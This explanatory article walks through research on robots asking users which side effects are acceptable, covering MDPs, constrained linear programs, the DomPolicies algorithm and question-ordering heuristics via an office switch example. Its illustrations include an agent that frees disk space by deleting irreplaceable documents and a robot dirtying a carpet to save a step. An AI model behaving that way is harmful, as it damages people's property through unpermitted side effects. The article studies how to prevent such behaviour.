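# Asking people which side effects matter before a robot acts

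## Why a robot has to ask, and the terms needed to say so

In research on robots and automated planning, a side effect is a change a robot makes to its surroundings that is not part of its goal. It is negative if someone affected minds it. Robots cause side effects all the time, and although most are harmless, a robot often cannot tell which ones are. One remedy is to have the robot ask the person who set the goal. This is easy when only one thing, such as a carpet, might change, but it gets harder when many things might change and the person will tolerate only a question or two.

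*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) gives a small example in which a user tells an office robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The floor has one carpet, three boxes and three doors. Door 1 is open, and doors 2 and 3 are shut. The quickest route crosses the carpet and dirties it. The robot can instead go through door 1, push box 1 or box 2 aside, and open door 2, or it can walk around all the boxes and open only door 2. The boxes might hold something fragile, and the user knows what is in them but the robot does not. The paper ranks these four routes but gives no numbers for them. The step counts below were added for illustration, as was a fifth route, a long detour that disturbs nothing the robot is unsure about.

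| Route to the switch | What it changes on the way | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 5 |
| Past box 1 | box 1, door 2 | 6 |
| Past box 2 | box 2, door 2 | 7 |
| Around the boxes | door 2 | 8 |
| Long detour | nothing in doubt | 12 |

If only steps count, the robot takes the carpet.

### What instructions leave out

The user could have mentioned the carpet, but people often leave out such details. According to Zhang and colleagues, people lack the time, patience or foresight to go through everything, and they may wrongly assume the robot has common sense, for instance about what a cat does when a door stays open. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) adds that people also leave out details on purpose, when they think the details are irrelevant or that the robot already knows them.

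The same problem arises in contracts between people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a robot's reward function (the score it receives for each action in each situation) to a contract. A seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Economists have several explanations for such gaps. Drafters cannot think of every contingency, and working out and writing down the ones they can think of may cost more than it is worth. Some contingencies cannot be described clearly, or no court could verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart to each explanation in reward design, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies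 the same argument to language models but adds no new evidence for it.

One reason on their list for leaving a contract incomplete is that the parties expect to renegotiate once they know more. A user who says only "turn off the switch" may be doing the same. This is a sensible way to save effort, provided the robot asks her when something turns out to matter.

Designers can't fill the gaps much better than users can. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and continued its cycle, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product went on sale in Asia. Asking people would probably not have prevented either accident, because the second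 machine mistook hair for dust and the first presumably had no category for what it had run over.

The switch robot has a different problem. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing a change from recognising it as undesirable. For example, a robot may detect the scratch it left on a wall but have no information that anybody minds. Similarly, the switch robot's model accurately predicts the dirty carpet, but the robot doesn't know whether the user minds, which it can learn by asking.

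### Why an incomplete goal does damage

A robot may still have a reason to touch the carpet when its goal leaves the carpet out. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) explains that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. One of those variables may be something people care about.

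*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes the point in a form that fits the office better. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in it, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on its task. In the office, crossing the carpet takes 5 steps and the next best route takes 6. The objective has no penalty for dirtying the carpet, so the robot crosses it to save one step. The user might gladly have accepted a hundred extra steps to keep the carpet clean, but no term in the objective reflects that.

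The robot also leaves many things alone despite being indifferent to them. It never moves box 3 or opens door 3, because doing so saves nothing. Russell's "often" matters because only the variables whose change helps with the task are at risk.

Amodei and colleagues point out that subtracting points for a side effect, such as dirtying the carpet, works only for harms the designer has thought of. There are endless others, such as shorting a socket or damaging a wall. They also expect side effects to be bad on average, since the present state of a room tends to reflect what people want. Somebody shut door 2, and somebody put box 1 where it is. That is a fair reason for caution in general, but it does not tell the robot which of the two to leave alone.

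### The terms

Planners usually describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after action *a* in state *s*, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), a starting state *s*₀, and a discount factor γ, which can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that these transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

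A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of the robot taking each action in each state. Its value *V*^π is the total reward the robot can expect if it follows π from the start. In the switch example, every step has reward −1, γ is 1 and every action has only one possible outcome, so the carpet policy has value −5 and the detour policy −12.

An MDP is factored if each state is a list of feature values, where a feature is one property of the world that the model tracks. The slides for Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper show the start of such a list: the robot is at its initial location, door 1 is open, the carpet is clean. If the carpet, each box and each door have two possible values (clean or dirty, moved or unmoved, open or shut), those seven features make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, not counting the switch or the robot's location. Nobody wants to rule on 128 situations one by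 one, but ruling on seven features is feasible. People can also recognise a feature in a question, such as whether the robot may move box 1.

The robot sorts the features into three sets:

- **Free** features are those it knows it may change. The goal implies that its own location and the switch belong here.
- **Locked** features are those it knows it must not change. This set starts empty in the example; had the user warned the robot about a priceless vase, the vase would be in it.
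- **Unknown** features are those it has no word on: here the carpet, the three boxes and the three doors.

To the person, every feature is either free or locked. A feature is "unknown" only because the robot doesn't know which, and an answer moves it out of the unknown set. In the slides, the robot asks about boxes 1 and 2 and learns that it may move the first but not the second, so box 1 becomes free and box 2 locked. With the step counts above, these answers don't help, because the route past box 1 also requires opening door 2, which is still unknown. The robot has used up some of the user's patience and still faces the 12-step detour.

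The scheme rests on several assumptions. Zhang and colleagues require the robot's free set to be a subset of the person's free set, and its locked set a subset of hers, so the robot may not know whether a feature is free or locked, but it is never wrong about the features it has classified. Their 2020 paper also assumes that the robot is given its list of features and that the person understands the list. Each feature is either entirely free to change or entirely locked, although the 2018 paper acknowledges that a person might let a box move only a short way, or let inner doors stay open if the outer ones stay shut.

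### The conservative assumption and its price

Zhang and colleagues have the robot conservatively treat every unknown feature as locked until the person says it is free. A policy is then safe if it reaches the goal and changes only features known to be free. The best safe policy is called safely-optimal, and a standard optimisation program can compute it. At the start of the example, the robot's safely-optimal policy is the detour.

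If the user does not care about the carpet, the detour wastes seven steps, and Zhang and colleagues remark that needless effort can itself surprise a user. In the 2020 version of the example there is no detour, and every path to the switch changes something the robot does not know it may change. The robot could then satisfy the rule by standing still. The paper therefore also requires the policy to bring the robot to the goal, which leaves the robot with no safe policy until somebody answers a question. If the user forbids changing the carpet and also forbids changing door 2, both are locked and no route remains. The robot should then stop and tell the user that it cannot reach the goal safely.

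Among other people's belongings, it seems safer for a robot to treat unknown features as forbidden to change, at least while some safe route exists. If it wrongly treats a harmless change as forbidden, it takes at most seven extra steps here. A robot that assumed it was free to change every unknown feature would always reach the switch in 5 steps, but it could ruin a carpet or whatever was in box 1, and it has no estimate of how bad that would be.

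The rule becomes less practical as the model grows more detailed. If the model tracked every scuff on the floor, the robot could not move unless the free set grew too. Zhang and colleagues treat the robot's own movement as obviously permitted, but someone would have to grant many more such permissions before a real robot could work under the rule.

Asking about every unknown feature would remove the uncertainty at once, but the robot would ask seven questions to save at most seven steps. Zhang and colleagues reject this approach as unbearably tedious. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback is generally hard to collect and may arrive late or be biased. The robot therefore has to choose which features to ask about.

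### Where the idea came from

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) is a precursor to the conservative assumption, but it uses the opposite default. It applies Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being to more ordinary harms. In one example, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free disk space does so by deleting irreplaceable documents.

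They gave the planner two kinds of condition. The first, *dont-disturb*(*C*), covers whatever must never be spoiled. If *C* is true at the start, it must still be true after every action, and this requirement overrides the goal. The second, *restore*(*C*), covers tidiness. If *C* is true at the start, it need only be true again when the plan has finished. The goal overrides this requirement, so it lapses if the goal requires *C* to be false.

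Under a rule against deleting any file not backed up on tape, a planner that considers deleting such a file can archive it first, or drop the deletion and look for another way to free space. If there is no other way, the agent refuses the order. In the office, *dont-disturb* on the clean carpet would rule out the 5-step route. *Restore* on door 2, which is shut, would still allow the 8-step route. The robot would shut the door behind it, but would go through even if the door would not shut.

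Zhang and colleagues keep two parts of this. The robot is responsible only for what it changes from the starting state, so it need not protect a file that was already exposed, and a constraint outranks the goal. But they reverse the default. Weld and Etzioni allowed any change that nobody had written a condition about, which left the user to foresee every harm. They recognised that users have different notions of harm, and used this as an argument against engineering safety into a machine by hand, but they offered no procedure for finding out a particular user's notion. They also assumed complete information and a world that only the agent changes, and listed both among the problems left open. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, objects that writing out every safety constraint this way is labour-intensive and brittle. The objection seems right,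 for the same reasons that contracts are incomplete.

Amodei and colleagues brought the problem to machine learning in 2016, with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. They argued that a designer who writes "perform task X" usually means "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Since nobody can list those constraints, they looked for general methods, including a penalty for any change to the environment. They also found it unsatisfying to avoid all side effects, because there is no need to avoid one that everyone likes. A side effect matters if it harms someone's interests, and they thought practical systems that could model this in a general way were still a long way off.

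Two years later, Zhang and colleagues took a more direct approach and let the robot ask. This spares the user from having to foresee everything, and the robot doesn't have to infer her wishes from a general theory of what people like. The robot must first find which unknown features are worth asking about, then choose among the possible questions. How it chooses depends on whether it already has a safe policy. The questions need a form that the user can answer reliably. Her answers have to become constraints on the robot's planning, and someone should check the resulting policy before the robot moves. The robot still needs some other protection against anything that its model leaves out and the user doesn't mention.

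## Finding the side effects worth asking about

A question about a side effect is worth asking only if some answer would change what the robot does. To find such questions, the robot plans the same task several times under different assumptions about what it is allowed to change, and notes which features its best plans change. This requires a planner that accepts a list of forbidden changes and a way to choose which lists to try, because there are usually too many to try them all.

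### Planning under a list of forbidden changes

Zhang and colleagues plan with a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all weighted sums of the unknowns. Each unknown is an occupancy measure *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected discounted number of times the robot will be in state *s* and take action *a*. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the robot's first action counts as 1, its second as 0.9 and its third as 0.81. In the switch example γ is 1 and nothing is random, so each state-action pair on the chosen route has an occupancy of 1 and every other pair has an occupancy of 0.

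```
maximise     Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to   Σ_{a′} x(s′,a′) = γ Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) T(s′ | s,a) + δ(s′,s₀)
                 for every state s′

             x(s,a) = 0
                 for every action a, and every state s in which a locked
                 or unknown feature differs from its starting value

             x(s,a) ≥ 0   for every s and a
```

The objective multiplies each action's reward by its occupancy, the expected number of times the robot takes it, and adds the results. The carpet route has five state-action pairs, each with occupancy 1 and reward −1, so its total is −5.

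The first constraint makes the visits consistent with how the robot's actions change the state. The term δ(*s′*, *s*₀) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the constraint as conservation of flow, meaning that the discounted rate at which the robot enters a state equals the rate at which it leaves. In the example, the run ends when the switch goes off, so the flow stops there. Without this constraint, the best solution would set every occupancy to zero, because the robot is penalized only for the steps it takes.

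The second constraint encodes the permissions. It applies directly only to states in which a forbidden change has already happened, but together with the flow constraint it also blocks the actions that lead there. For example, stepping onto the carpet takes the robot into a state where the carpet is dirty. Every action in that state has occupancy zero, so nothing flows out of it. The flow constraint then allows nothing to flow in, so the step onto the carpet must also have occupancy zero.

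The same reasoning applies when outcomes are random, but it is then very strict. An action with a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking box 1 gets zero occupancy, just like an action that certainly knocks it, so a robot with clumsy wheels might have no permitted plan left. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues (2020) suggest putting an upper bound on the occupancy of unsafe states instead of forcing it to zero. The bound must be chosen carefully because occupancy counts every step spent in an unsafe state, and a box that has moved stays moved. With γ at 1, a 1% chance of moving the box ten steps before the end adds 0.1 to the total, while the same chance one step before the end adds only 0.01.

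To enforce the requirement to reach the goal, the 2020 program adds a constraint that sets a minimum occupancy for goal states. The robot's policy then comes from the solved occupancies. In state *s*, it takes action *a* with probability *x*(*s*, *a*) divided by the total occupancy of *s*. This rule doesn't define an action for states whose total occupancy is zero. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that any action will do in those states because the robot never reaches them. This is true only if the model is right, and a robot that somebody pushed off its route would have to plan again.

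In *On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) credit the linear program to Eitan Altman's 1999 work on constrained Markov decision processes. A designer can add constraints to a linear program more easily than to the more common methods, which compute the value of each state step by step.

The second constraint forbids even temporary changes, so a robot without permission for door 2 may not open it and then shut it again. The constraint also applies regardless of who made a change. If a colleague shut door 1 while the robot was working, every state from then on would be forbidden. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that only the robot changes features, and they list this assumption among those that future work could relax.

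### Dominating policies and relevant features

With this planner the robot can work out what it would do under any set of answers. Suppose the user would lock some set Φ of the unknown features and free the rest. The robot adds Φ to the features it already knows are locked, treats the others as free, and solves the program. Zhang and colleagues call the result a dominating policy, and define the set of them as

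Γ = { arg max *V*^π over π in Π_Φ : Φ ⊆ Φ_? }

where Φ_? is the set of unknown features and Π_Φ is the set of policies that change neither the features in Φ nor any feature already known to be locked. The name is a little misleading, since a dominating policy need not beat all the others. It only has to be the best one allowed under at least one possible set of answers.

An unknown feature is relevant if at least one dominating policy changes it. In the switch example, all five routes are dominating policies, and together they change four unknown features: the carpet, box 1, box 2 and door 2.

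A side effect is relevant only if the user's answer could give the robot a better route or rule one out, no matter how much she cares about it. Even if box 3 holds something very fragile, the robot has no reason to ask about it, because it will leave the box alone whatever she says. The same is true of door 3. The robot doesn't need to ask about door 1 either, since that door is already open and no good route involves shutting it.

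Which features are relevant depends on the layout and the goal, so a robot with a new task has to work them out again. Suppose pushing box 3 aside and opening door 3 gave a 10-step route that avoided both the carpet and door 2. If the user locked the carpet and door 2, this route would be shorter than the 12-step detour, so box 3 and door 3 would become relevant.

The user's answers also change which side effects are worth asking about. Once she allows changes to the carpet, the robot can take its 5-step route and has no more questions to ask. If she rules out changes to the carpet and then to door 2, the robot no longer needs to ask about the two boxes, because both box routes need door 2.

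The definition assumes that each feature's status is independent of the others', so the robot learns nothing about box 2 from a "yes" about box 1. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption for most of their 2018 paper.

### How DomPolicies works

The obvious way to find every dominating policy is to solve the program once for each subset of the unknown features. Seven unknown features have 2⁷ = 128 subsets, and each additional feature doubles the work. Most of that work is unnecessary because, for example, locking box 3 has no effect if the robot wouldn't have touched it anyway.

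DomPolicies, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose, considers locking a feature only after it has found a best plan that changes that feature. It builds up the dominating policies and the relevant features together:

1. **Lines 1–4** create four empty records: the dominating policies found so far, Γ′; the relevant features found so far, Φ′; the subsets already examined; and a history β, used for pruning.
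2. **Line 5** makes an agenda of all subsets of Φ′ that the algorithm has not examined. Since Φ′ starts empty, the agenda holds only the empty set.
3. **Lines 6–7** start a loop that runs until the agenda is empty. Each pass takes the smallest subset on the agenda, Φ.
4. **Line 8** checks Φ against β. If an earlier result already covers it, the algorithm skips the planning.
5. **Lines 9–10** otherwise solve the linear program with Φ locked and every other unknown feature free.
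6. **Lines 11–13** record the outcome. If there is a policy π, the algorithm adds it to Γ′ and stores the pair (Φ, *R*) in β, where *R* is the set of unknown features that π changes. If there is no policy, it stores (Φ, ∅).
7. **Line 14** adds the features that π changes to Φ′.
8. **Lines 15–16** mark Φ as examined and rebuild the agenda, which may now be longer because Φ′ may have grown.
9. **Line 17** returns Γ′ and Φ′.

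The check on line 8 skips Φ if β contains a pair (*L*, *R*) such that *L* ⊆ Φ and Φ ∩ *R* = ∅. This is sound because the algorithm has already found the best policy with *L* locked, and that policy is also the best with Φ locked. Φ locks everything in *L* and perhaps more, so it allows no new policies. The policy already found changes only *R*, and Φ locks nothing in *R*, so that policy is still allowed.

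A pair with an empty *R* is especially useful because it rules out every larger set that contains *L*. *R* is empty either when the best policy changes nothing that is in doubt, so further locks cannot affect it, or when no policy exists, since adding locks will not create one.

The algorithm solves the smallest subsets first because each result can only prune sets of the same size or larger. If it started with the largest sets, it would solve many of them unnecessarily.

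### The switch example in full

The algorithm solves the program five times.

| Features locked | Best route | Steps | Unknown features it changes | New to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | across the carpet | 5 | carpet | carpet |
| carpet | past box 1 | 6 | box 1, door 2 | box 1, door 2 |
| carpet, box 1 | past box 2 | 7 | box 2, door 2 | box 2 |
| carpet, door 2 | long detour | 12 | none | none |
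| carpet, box 1, box 2 | around the boxes | 8 | door 2 | none |

With nothing locked, the robot crosses the carpet, so the algorithm adds the carpet to the list and stores the pair (∅, {carpet}). The agenda now contains only the set {carpet}. With the carpet locked, the robot goes past box 1 and through door 2, so the algorithm adds both features to the list.

Three features have eight subsets, and the algorithm has examined two. It next considers box 1 alone and door 2 alone, and skips both because the stored pair (∅, {carpet}) shows that the robot would still cross the carpet if either were locked and the carpet were free. For the same reason, the algorithm never has to solve any non-empty set that leaves the carpet free.

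The algorithm then locks the carpet and box 1 together and finds the route past box 2, which adds the fourth and last feature to the list and raises the number of subsets to sixteen. Locking the carpet and door 2 leaves only the detour, which changes none of the features in doubt, so the algorithm stores an empty *R* and can skip every larger set containing those two. Locking the carpet and box 2 needs no planning either, because the route past box 1 is still open. The last set it solves is the carpet with both boxes, where the robot goes around them.

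The algorithm has skipped eleven of the sixteen subsets, the same number that Zhang and colleagues report for their version. Seven of these do not contain the carpet. Three contain the carpet, door 2, and one or both boxes. The eleventh contains only the carpet and box 2.

Box 3, door 3 and door 1 never appear in the table, and the algorithm never tried locking any of them. It solved five programs where the obvious method would have solved 128, and the user now has to answer at most four questions instead of seven.

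### Why it misses nothing

The algorithm never tests most of the combinations, but Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper shows that testing them would not bring out any new routes. For example, locking box 3 together with something else cannot bring out a route that the algorithm has not seen. The argument is close to the one behind the pruning rule.

Suppose the algorithm has missed a dominating policy π, which is the best one when some set *L* of features is locked. Split *L* into *A*, the features on the algorithm's final list, and *B*, the rest. *B* can't be empty, because the algorithm examines every subset of its final list. It has therefore also examined *A* and found a best policy π′ for it. This policy changes nothing in *B*, because any feature it changed would be on the list. So π′ is still allowed when *B* is locked too, and it is still the best, since extra locks only rule out other policies.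 That makes π′ the best policy for *L*, so it is π, and the algorithm did not miss it.

Suppose *L* consists of the carpet, which is on the list, and box 3, which is not. With the carpet locked, the robot goes past box 1. That route doesn't disturb box 3, so locking box 3 too makes no difference.

The last step of the proof assumes the best policy is unique. If two routes tie, the algorithm may return only one, but it is still guaranteed to find an equally good policy for every set of locks. Ties can also add an unnecessary item to the list of side effects to ask about. If a route that shoved box 3 aside also took 8 steps, the solver might pick it over the route around the boxes, and box 3 would go on the list even though asking about it could not save any steps. A designer could prevent this by breaking ties in favour of the policy that changes less.

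### What it costs

In the worst case the algorithm solves one program for every subset of the relevant features, or 2^*n* programs if there are *n* of them. How close it comes to this depends on how the routes are related. Zhang and colleagues give three small graphs in which a robot can reach a switch by crossing various carpets:

- In the first, the algorithm solves *n* + 1 programs for *n* carpets. It locks nothing, then the first carpet, then the first two, and so on. This is how the search goes when each route crosses one carpet and the routes have a clear order of preference.
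- The second also takes *n* + 1, one with nothing locked and one for each carpet locked by itself. That happens if the best route crosses every carpet and locking any one of them sends the robot onto a route that crosses none.
- The third has three carpets, and the algorithm has to solve half of the eight subsets.

Pruning fails completely in a long corridor with *n* carpets, where the robot can avoid each one separately by taking a short detour. Every combination of locks then has its own best route, so the algorithm has to solve a program for each combination. That means 1,024 programs for ten carpets and over a million for twenty. This is frustrating because the decisions are independent, and a person would consider the carpets one at a time.

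Zhang and colleagues report that the relevant features in their experiments can be considerably fewer than the unknown ones, but the results give only modest support for expecting this in general. They ran 1,500 trials on a simulated 6-by-6 floor with ten carpets placed at random. Layouts with very few relevant carpets were less common, and in some layouts all ten were relevant. This is partly because the robot received no penalty for walking on carpet but a random penalty of up to 1 for each bare cell, so almost every carpet was potentially useful to it. An office in which most objects are out of the robot's way should give a shorter list of relevant features, but the experiments didn't test this.

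Each program can also be large, because it has one unknown for every pair of state and action, and each added feature multiplies the number of states. Ten carpets on a 6-by-6 floor make 36 × 2¹⁰ = 36,864 combinations of location and carpet condition, and forty carpets on a 10-by-10 floor make about 110 trillion.

In simple navigation, the planner can avoid this by treating a locked carpet as a wall and a free one as ordinary floor, which reduces the second problem to a hundred cells. This applies an alternative that Zhang and colleagues mention, removing unsafe actions from the model before planning. It works less well for boxes, because a moved box may block something else.

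They also mention putting a heavy penalty on unsafe states. The penalty has to be heavy enough that the robot avoids those states. With 5 points off for each changed feature, the carpet route would lose 10 points and the detour 12, so the robot would dirty the carpet. Approximate planning methods can handle larger problems, but may lose the guarantee of safety, optimality or both.

### Shortcuts for larger problems

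For problems too big to search completely, Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways of doing less.

One method uses the limit on how many features the robot may ask about. If it can ask about only one feature, it can ignore both routes that move a box, since each needs two permissions. Only the carpet route and the route around the boxes could become available.

Another technique merges features that always share the same status. If the user allows either all boxes to move or none, the robot can treat them as one feature. In the example, this leaves three relevant features and four programs to solve. The robot no longer has to consider the route past box 2, because whenever box 2 may move, box 1 may too, and the route past box 1 is quicker. Zhang and colleagues specify that the connection between the features must be guaranteed. In their slides, the user allows the robot to move box 1 but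 not box 2. A robot that had merged the two boxes and applied her permission for box 1 to both would have moved box 2 against her instructions.

The search is harder when permissions depend on conditions. For example, a user might let door 2 stay open at some times but want it shut again at others. In the worst case, tracking every condition could mean considering as many cases as there are states. The robot can instead assume that it must always shut the door again, which takes one extra step. It may shut a door unnecessarily, but it will not leave open a door that should be shut.

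The simplest shortcut is a time limit. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated 10-by-10 floor with 40 carpets and 20 walls. They let the search for relevant features run for five seconds, then had the robot choose its question from the features found. The robot could not tell from an incomplete list whether a safe policy existed, so it checked this with the linear program. If the program has a solution with every unknown feature locked, the robot has a safe policy and can act. If the program has no solution even with every unknown feature free, no safe policy exists and the robot can stop asking. Otherwise, the robot asks another question.

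### Why a poor search is still safe

These shortcuts can make the robot ask worse questions, but they don't make it act unsafely, because DomPolicies only plans for hypothetical situations. The carpet route is on its list of policies from the first pass, but the robot still isn't allowed to take it. Before it moves, the robot solves the program again with the permissions it actually has, and anything it hasn't asked about stays locked.

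Suppose that the search in the office stops after two programs. It has found the carpet, box 1 and door 2, but not box 2. The robot asks about all three and learns that only door 2 is free. It then walks around the boxes in 8 steps. It might have needed only 7 if it had known to ask about box 2, but it has still touched nothing without permission.

A robot that starts with a safe policy can always fall back on it, so a bad question wastes the user's time but leaves the robot no worse off. Without one, the robot might ask many useless questions. In the worst case it asks about every unknown feature, and by then it will have found a safe policy if one exists.

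Approximation becomes dangerous in the final plan. A crude solver on line 10 of DomPolicies at worst puts the wrong features on the list, but using the same solver to compute the plan that the robot carries out could send the robot across the carpet. The final plan has to satisfy the constraints exactly, and even then it protects only the features that the model contains.

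## Choosing questions when no policy is known to be safe

Without the long detour, the switch robot has no safe policy until the user lets it dirty the carpet or open door 2. In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper, a robot in this situation asks about one unknown feature at a time, and the user replies that the feature is free or locked. The robot stops once it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible on average.

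The average is over the answers the user might give, so the robot needs an estimate of how likely each answer is. The paper assumes that the robot starts with a probability *p*(φ) that each unknown feature φ is free, and that the features are independent. If these probabilities are wrong, the robot may ask more questions than it needs to, but it still acts only on permissions the user has given.

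Each answer affects which question is best to ask next, so a complete plan for asking is a decision tree. To find the best tree, Zhang and colleagues treat the conversation as a Markov decision process. A state records which features are free, locked and unknown, and an action is a question. With *n* relevant features there are 3ⁿ states, or about 4.8 million for fourteen features. That is far fewer than the 87 billion orders in which the robot could ask fourteen questions, but still a lot to compute while somebody waits. Their faster alternative is to score each possible next question, ask the one with the best score, and score the rest again after the answer.

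### Two ways to finish

In the office without the detour, the DomPolicies search produces four feature sets, one for each dominating policy: {carpet}, {box 1, door 2}, {box 2, door 2} and {door 2}. The robot has a safe policy if the user frees every feature in one of these sets, but no safe policy exists if every set contains a feature she has locked.

Proving that no safe policy exists is therefore a set-cover problem, in which the task is to cover every feature set with as few locked features as possible. A locked feature covers every set that contains it. In the office, locking the carpet and door 2 covers all four sets.

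Finding a safe policy is a different problem, because the robot needs every feature in one set rather than one feature from every set. Zhang and colleagues turn it into a set-cover problem too, using an idea from linear programming. *A Branch and Cut Algorithm for the Halfspace Depth Problem* (2009) defines an irreducible infeasible subsystem as a group of constraints that cannot all hold at once, though the rest could if any one were dropped. Making an infeasible program solvable requires dropping at least one constraint from every such group.

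In the robot's program, the relevant constraints are the locks on unknown features. An irreducible infeasible set (IIS) is a set of unknown features for which no safe policy exists when all of them are locked and the other unknown features are free. Freeing any one feature in the set makes a safe policy possible. An engineer repairing a linear program can drop any constraint, but the robot can only ask the user about a lock, and the user may keep it.

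The two conditions for stopping are then

```
a safe policy exists      if   Φ_F ∩ Φ ≠ ∅   for every Φ in S_IIS

no safe policy exists     if   Φ_L ∩ Φ ≠ ∅   for every Φ in S_rel
```

where Φ_F and Φ_L are the features known to be free and locked, S_IIS is the collection of IISs, and S_rel is the collection of feature sets from the dominating policies. Permissions cover the IISs, and refusals cover the feature sets.

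The office has only one IIS, {carpet, door 2}. Neither box is in it, so no question about a box can help the robot find its first safe policy. If the user says that box 1 may move, the robot still needs permission for door 2, and with that permission it could simply walk around the boxes. If she says that box 1 must stay put, the robot still has to find out about the carpet and door 2. Box questions become useful only later, when the robot has a safe route and wants a shorter one. (In the version of the map that Zhang and colleagues use in 2020, the robot cannot walk around the boxes, so there it does have to ask about them.)

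The robot should therefore ask about either the carpet or door 2, and ask about the other only if the user refuses. If each has an even chance of being free, it asks 1.5 questions on average in either order. The order still matters to the user, because permission for the carpet allows a 5-step route, while permission for door 2 allows an 8-step route. The method does not account for this difference, and the paper leaves the values of policies to future work. A designer could at least break ties by choosing the question that might allow the shorter route.

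If the user locks both, the robot has proved that no safe policy exists. The proof holds only if the model is accurate, and the model may lack a route that the user knows about.

### How the order changes the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues use a smaller map to show how much the order of questions can matter. One route to the switch changes features 1 and 2, and the other changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 can block both routes on its own, and features 2 and 3 can block them together, so the IISs are {1} and {2, 3}. The chance of being free is 0.5 for feature 1 and 0.6 for each of the others.

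One natural rule is to pick the route that is most likely to be safe and ask about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 chance of being safe, so the rule starts with feature 2 or feature 3. Say it starts with feature 2. If the user says that it is free, the robot asks about feature 1, and her answer settles the matter. If she says that feature 2 is locked, only the other route is left. The robot then asks about feature 3, and if that is free it needs a third question, about feature 1. The expected number of questions is

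```
0.6 × 2  +  0.4 × (2 + 0.6)  =  2.24
```

Now suppose the robot starts with feature 1. Half the time it is locked, and the robot can stop after one question. Otherwise it asks about feature 2, and about feature 3 only if feature 2 is locked:

```
1  +  0.5 × (1 + 0.4)  =  1.7
```

No other order does better. The likeliest-route rule does badly because it chooses questions only by the chance of getting permission. It delays asking about feature 1, the feature least likely to be free, even though a refusal on that feature would end the conversation at once.

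The robot should not always begin with the feature that both routes share. Suppose feature 1 has a 0.9 chance of being unlocked and each of the others has a 0.1 chance. A safe policy then exists with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.171, so the robot will most likely have to prove that none exists. The quickest way to do that is usually to find that features 2 and 3 are both locked.

| Order of questions | Chances 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | Chances 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 |
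|---|---|---|
| Feature 1; then 2 if 1 is free; then 3 if 2 is locked | 1.70 | 2.71 |
| Feature 2; then 1 if 2 is free, otherwise 3; then 1 if 3 is free | 2.24 | 2.09 |

With the new probabilities, asking about feature 1 first usually gets a "yes", and the robot still has to ask about the other two features. The order that took 2.24 questions before is now the best one.

### The two heuristics

A good scoring rule has to credit progress both towards finding a safe policy and towards proving that none exists. Zhang and colleagues start from two quantities. Δ_IIS(φ) is the expected number of IISs covered by asking about φ, which is *p*(φ) times the number of uncovered IISs containing φ. Δ_rel(φ) is the expected number of feature sets covered, which is (1 − *p*(φ)) times the number of uncovered feature sets containing φ.

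Their set-cover heuristic divides each quantity by the number of sets still to be covered, and adds the results:

```
h_SC(φ)  =  Δ_IIS(φ) / |S_IIS|  +  Δ_rel(φ) / |S_rel|
```

The robot asks about the feature with the highest score. When the chances for features 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot starts with feature 1 and follows the best order.

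After each answer, the robot updates both collections. If a feature is free, the robot deletes every IIS that contains it and removes the feature from the remaining feature sets, since it can no longer block a route. If the feature is locked, the robot deletes every feature set that contains it and removes the feature from the remaining IISs.

With the chances 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the set-cover heuristic picks the wrong first question. Feature 1 scores 0.55 and the others 0.5, so the robot asks about feature 1 first and needs 2.71 questions on average. The score weights both endings equally, although the robot has an 83% chance of ending with no safe policy.

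The inverse-coverage-ratio heuristic takes those odds into account. It estimates how many questions the robot still needs:

```
ICR  =  P(safe) × |S_IIS| / max Δ_IIS   +   P(none) × |S_rel| / max Δ_rel
```

P(safe) is the probability that a safe policy exists, and P(none) is the probability that none does. If a safe policy exists, the robot has to cover every IIS before it stops, so it can expect to cover at least P(safe) × |S_IIS| of them. Dividing this by the most IISs that any single question can be expected to cover gives an optimistic estimate of the number of questions needed. The other half of the formula does the same for the feature sets.

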